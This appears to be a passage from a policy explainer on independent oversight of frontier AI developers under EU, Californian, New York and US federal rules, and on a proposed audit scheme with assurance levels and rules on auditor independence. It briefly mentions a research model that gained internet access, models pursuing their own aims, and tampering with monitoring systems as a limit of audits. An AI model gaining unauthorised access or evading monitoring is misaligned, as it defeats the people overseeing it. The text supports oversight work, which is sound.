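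The developer explains its choice of evaluator in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report is due by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the office considers the company to be acting in good faith. By then the evaluator has usually finished, so the office can object to a poor choice but is unlikely to prevent it. The office has held a workshop on the subject and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, but the code does not provide for a list of approved evaluators.

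The code gives outside evaluators better terms than most have had so far. It treats 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests and calls for access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate. For testing after release, the online edition of the code, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, says developers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's contracts for testing unreleased models require its written approval before an assessor publishes anything.

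### Enforcement in Brussels

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Of the three laws, this provides the clearest route to a review by someone the developer did not choose.

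Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, 3% is €600 million.

The office may not have enough people to use these powers often. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in the office's safety unit. They assumed that the strictest duties would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. A staff of 36 is roughly two to seven people per company. The office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent developers written questions, with additional ones for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers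 from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

Martino Lena argues that access alone will not solve the problem, because developers still partly define the standards that the office enforces. They decide what "safe" means, what makes a test conclusive and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose that these are their own decisions. She proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. Hungary has suggested expanding access by placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

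### Truthfulness without review in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and issue a report with every new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

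The law does not require anyone to hire an outside reviewer. But a company's framework must describe how it uses third parties, and the company must follow its framework, so a voluntary promise of outside review becomes enforceable once the framework includes it. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

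SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban would apply to a company that invented a test result, as some auditors in Gujarat invented pollution readings. It is much less useful against a sincere claim that rests on weak evidence, which a court would be unlikely to treat as a falsehood. Without access to the evidence, an outsider might never learn that it was weak. METR found this kind of weakness in Anthropic's August risk report, although it thought the conclusion was probably right.

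New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and its amendments the following March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law, though MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that several original provisions survived. Large developers will have to implement, publish and follow a framework, and all covered developers must file disclosures and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

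New York's law differs from California's mainly in who enforces it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the state's Department of Financial Services has broad powers to write rules as well as enforce them. As a financial regulator, the department is used to examining companies rather than waiting for complaints, but its rules will have to stay within a law built around disclosure. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, whereas California's cap is $1 million per violation. Even $3 million is a small sum for a company large enough to face either law's main duties.

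### Federal power over release

The US government has more leverage over developers than either state, though it comes from an executive order rather than a law passed by Congress. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under the procedure described in Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, national security agencies build a classified benchmark of how well models can hack. A developer may then ask whether its unreleased model is covered, and if it is, the government can examine it before release. The final order allows up to 30 days for this, whereas an earlier draft allowed 90, according to a commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

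Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, against Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and its other leading model for all users until 1 July, presumably because it could not quickly verify every user's nationality. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request, and calls the system a de facto approval requirement.

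In early August the administration reportedly completed the framework for voluntary testing but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release details in early November.

Some secrecy is reasonable. If the test questions were public, developers could train models on them and hostile states could learn what worries American agencies. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish the procedure, the grounds for a decision and the appeals process. The commentator on the June order objected that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so even the people building a model may not know how the government will judge it.

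By GAO's standard for oversight, the federal arrangement does well on independence from the developer and on power to enforce. No company chooses or pays the officials, and the events of June showed that they can take a model off the market. The arrangement fails on transparency, and outsiders cannot judge its technical quality because the government appears to have published no assessment of the models it restricted. The benchmark covers hacking, so a model that was mainly dangerous in biology, or that pursued aims of its own, might not qualify for examination.

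Officials who are independent of the developer may also decide on grounds other than the evidence, so their power to block a release can help enforce an independent review but can't replace it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that the administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over limits on the military use of Claude, and suggests that the feud explains the withdrawal better than the model itself does. This is only a suspicion, but nobody can refute it without published reasons for the decision. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as part of a wider pattern of government by executive discretion.

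### The proposal for frontier AI audits

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do the reviews. They define an audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", plus an evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts require deep and secure access to non-public information. The 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could win work from such a system, so they have an interest in the proposal as well as experience of the problem.

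The paper departs from existing practice mainly by proposing to audit the whole company. An auditor who finds a flagship product well protected may miss an internal model with fewer safeguards, or a change in settings the following week. OpenAI's shutdown in September illustrates this, since the model that gained internet access was a research model no customer had used.

One paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit. The costs it gives are its own rough estimates.

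| Level | Time | Access | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of a model, and some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | Partial view of the model's internals, safety records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
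| AAL-3 | Several years | Full view of all models, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with monitoring systems |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods unknown even to expert designers |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels. Cost is a weak objection to audits at the lower levels. A company with $500 million in revenue, just under California's threshold for a large developer, would spend at most about 0.12% of that revenue on an AAL-1 audit.

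### Rules on payment, conflicts and access

An auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues accept that this is not enough, because the auditor may still hope for repeat work. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards funding audits independently of the audited company, for example through an industry levy, a regulator-run fund or insurers. AAL-3 would require such independent funding.

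Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate estimates of risk. But an insurer pays no more than its policy limits, so it has less reason to care whether a disaster kills a thousand people or a million. According to the paper, insurance will probably help mainly with the ordinary risks of using AI.

Under the proposal, lead auditors could not hold shares in the company they audit, and other team members would have to disclose theirs. People moving between developers and audit firms would observe a cooling-off period, although recent employees might still help with narrow technical tasks. In other industries, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees raises doubts about the firm's independence. A firm with equal fees from each client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, but there are few frontier developers. AI may therefore need a higher limit,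 or auditors with other lines of business, according to the proposal.

Auditors would choose their own methods and could widen an inquiry as they went. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor would keep a record of its objections. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as a financial auditor may. Currently, a tester who has too little time or access usually reports that the evidence is limited, and the release goes ahead.

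### Licensed verifiers and the problem of shopping

Under a related proposal, a government would set the level of risk it was willing to accept and license private organisations to check whether developers stayed below it. Developers would choose among the licensed verifiers, who would compete to find cheaper and better methods. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate such bodies and given the developers they certified some protection from lawsuits.

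Supporters argue that private bodies can pay specialists more than a government can and update their methods faster. The obvious objection is that developers would look for the most lenient verifier. This could happen even if every verifier were honest. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is borderline and each of five verifiers has an independent 30% chance of approving it. If the developer can approach all five and use the best answer, its chance of approval is

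1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

If someone else assigns one verifier at random, the chance stays at 30%. Competition for repeat business would make the problem worse, because strict verifiers would lose clients to lenient ones.

A state could revoke the licences of careless verifiers, but it would first have to detect the carelessness, which is difficult when the harm is rare. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit body to inspect auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controls it. The body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts, so that a company cannot use the terms to select a friendly auditor. Assigning auditors at random would address the problem more directly,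 as it did in Gujarat, though it requires enough qualified verifiers to choose from.

Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad protection from liability in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. Victims would lose legal claims against the developer, which would then have less reason to be careful.

### Objections to compulsory audits

There are too few auditors for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people in this area. To add more, they propose bringing in accounting and security firms and training university researchers. A law that required audits before these new auditors were ready would encourage hurried work, so Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking auditing capacity and expanding the legal requirements as it grows.

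There are also no agreed, detailed criteria for auditing a frontier developer, and companies could meet a fixed checklist without becoming safer. The proposal would therefore fix the goals and let the methods change. That is sensible, but vague goals let a lenient auditor approve almost anything, so the plan depends heavily on someone inspecting the auditors.

Developers worry about leaks of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), trade secrets and dangerous biological details. To limit this risk, auditors could work on company premises or on monitored laptops, with different people seeing different material. Companies already accept similar arrangements when a potential buyer examines their accounts. The risk still grows with access, and an auditor with a full view of several rival companies would attract spies.

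Delay is a harder problem at the higher levels. An AAL-2 audit takes months, while developers may release major models only weeks apart. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and security, once or twice a year, and carry out shorter reviews when a company trains or releases a model. Automated monitoring would track daily changes. This avoids repeating the whole audit for each release, but a model with a new and dangerous ability would still need new tests, which take time.

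The last objection is that a certificate might make people trust a company more than the evidence justifies. The assurance levels partly address this, because auditors would have to state what each audit could not detect, and the audit would lapse when its assumptions no longer held. But investors and customers may not read about these limits. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, and the company could still describe itself in a press release as "independently audited".

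### Pilots so far

The early trials have been small. Brundage and colleagues cite METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report as an example of work at about AAL-1. In a separate technical trial, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested software from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools. The software lets an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. The trial covered only small systems that were not in production.

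The paper projected that AAL-2 audits would become possible by the middle of 2026, but no developer appears to have announced one by early December. METR's study of research at Anthropic, published in November, came closest in its access to internal data but addressed a single question about the pace of AI research. The AI Office has issued a *Call for participants* for a workshop on embedding evaluators in companies, which might eventually give a public authority the kind of access that METR received by invitation.
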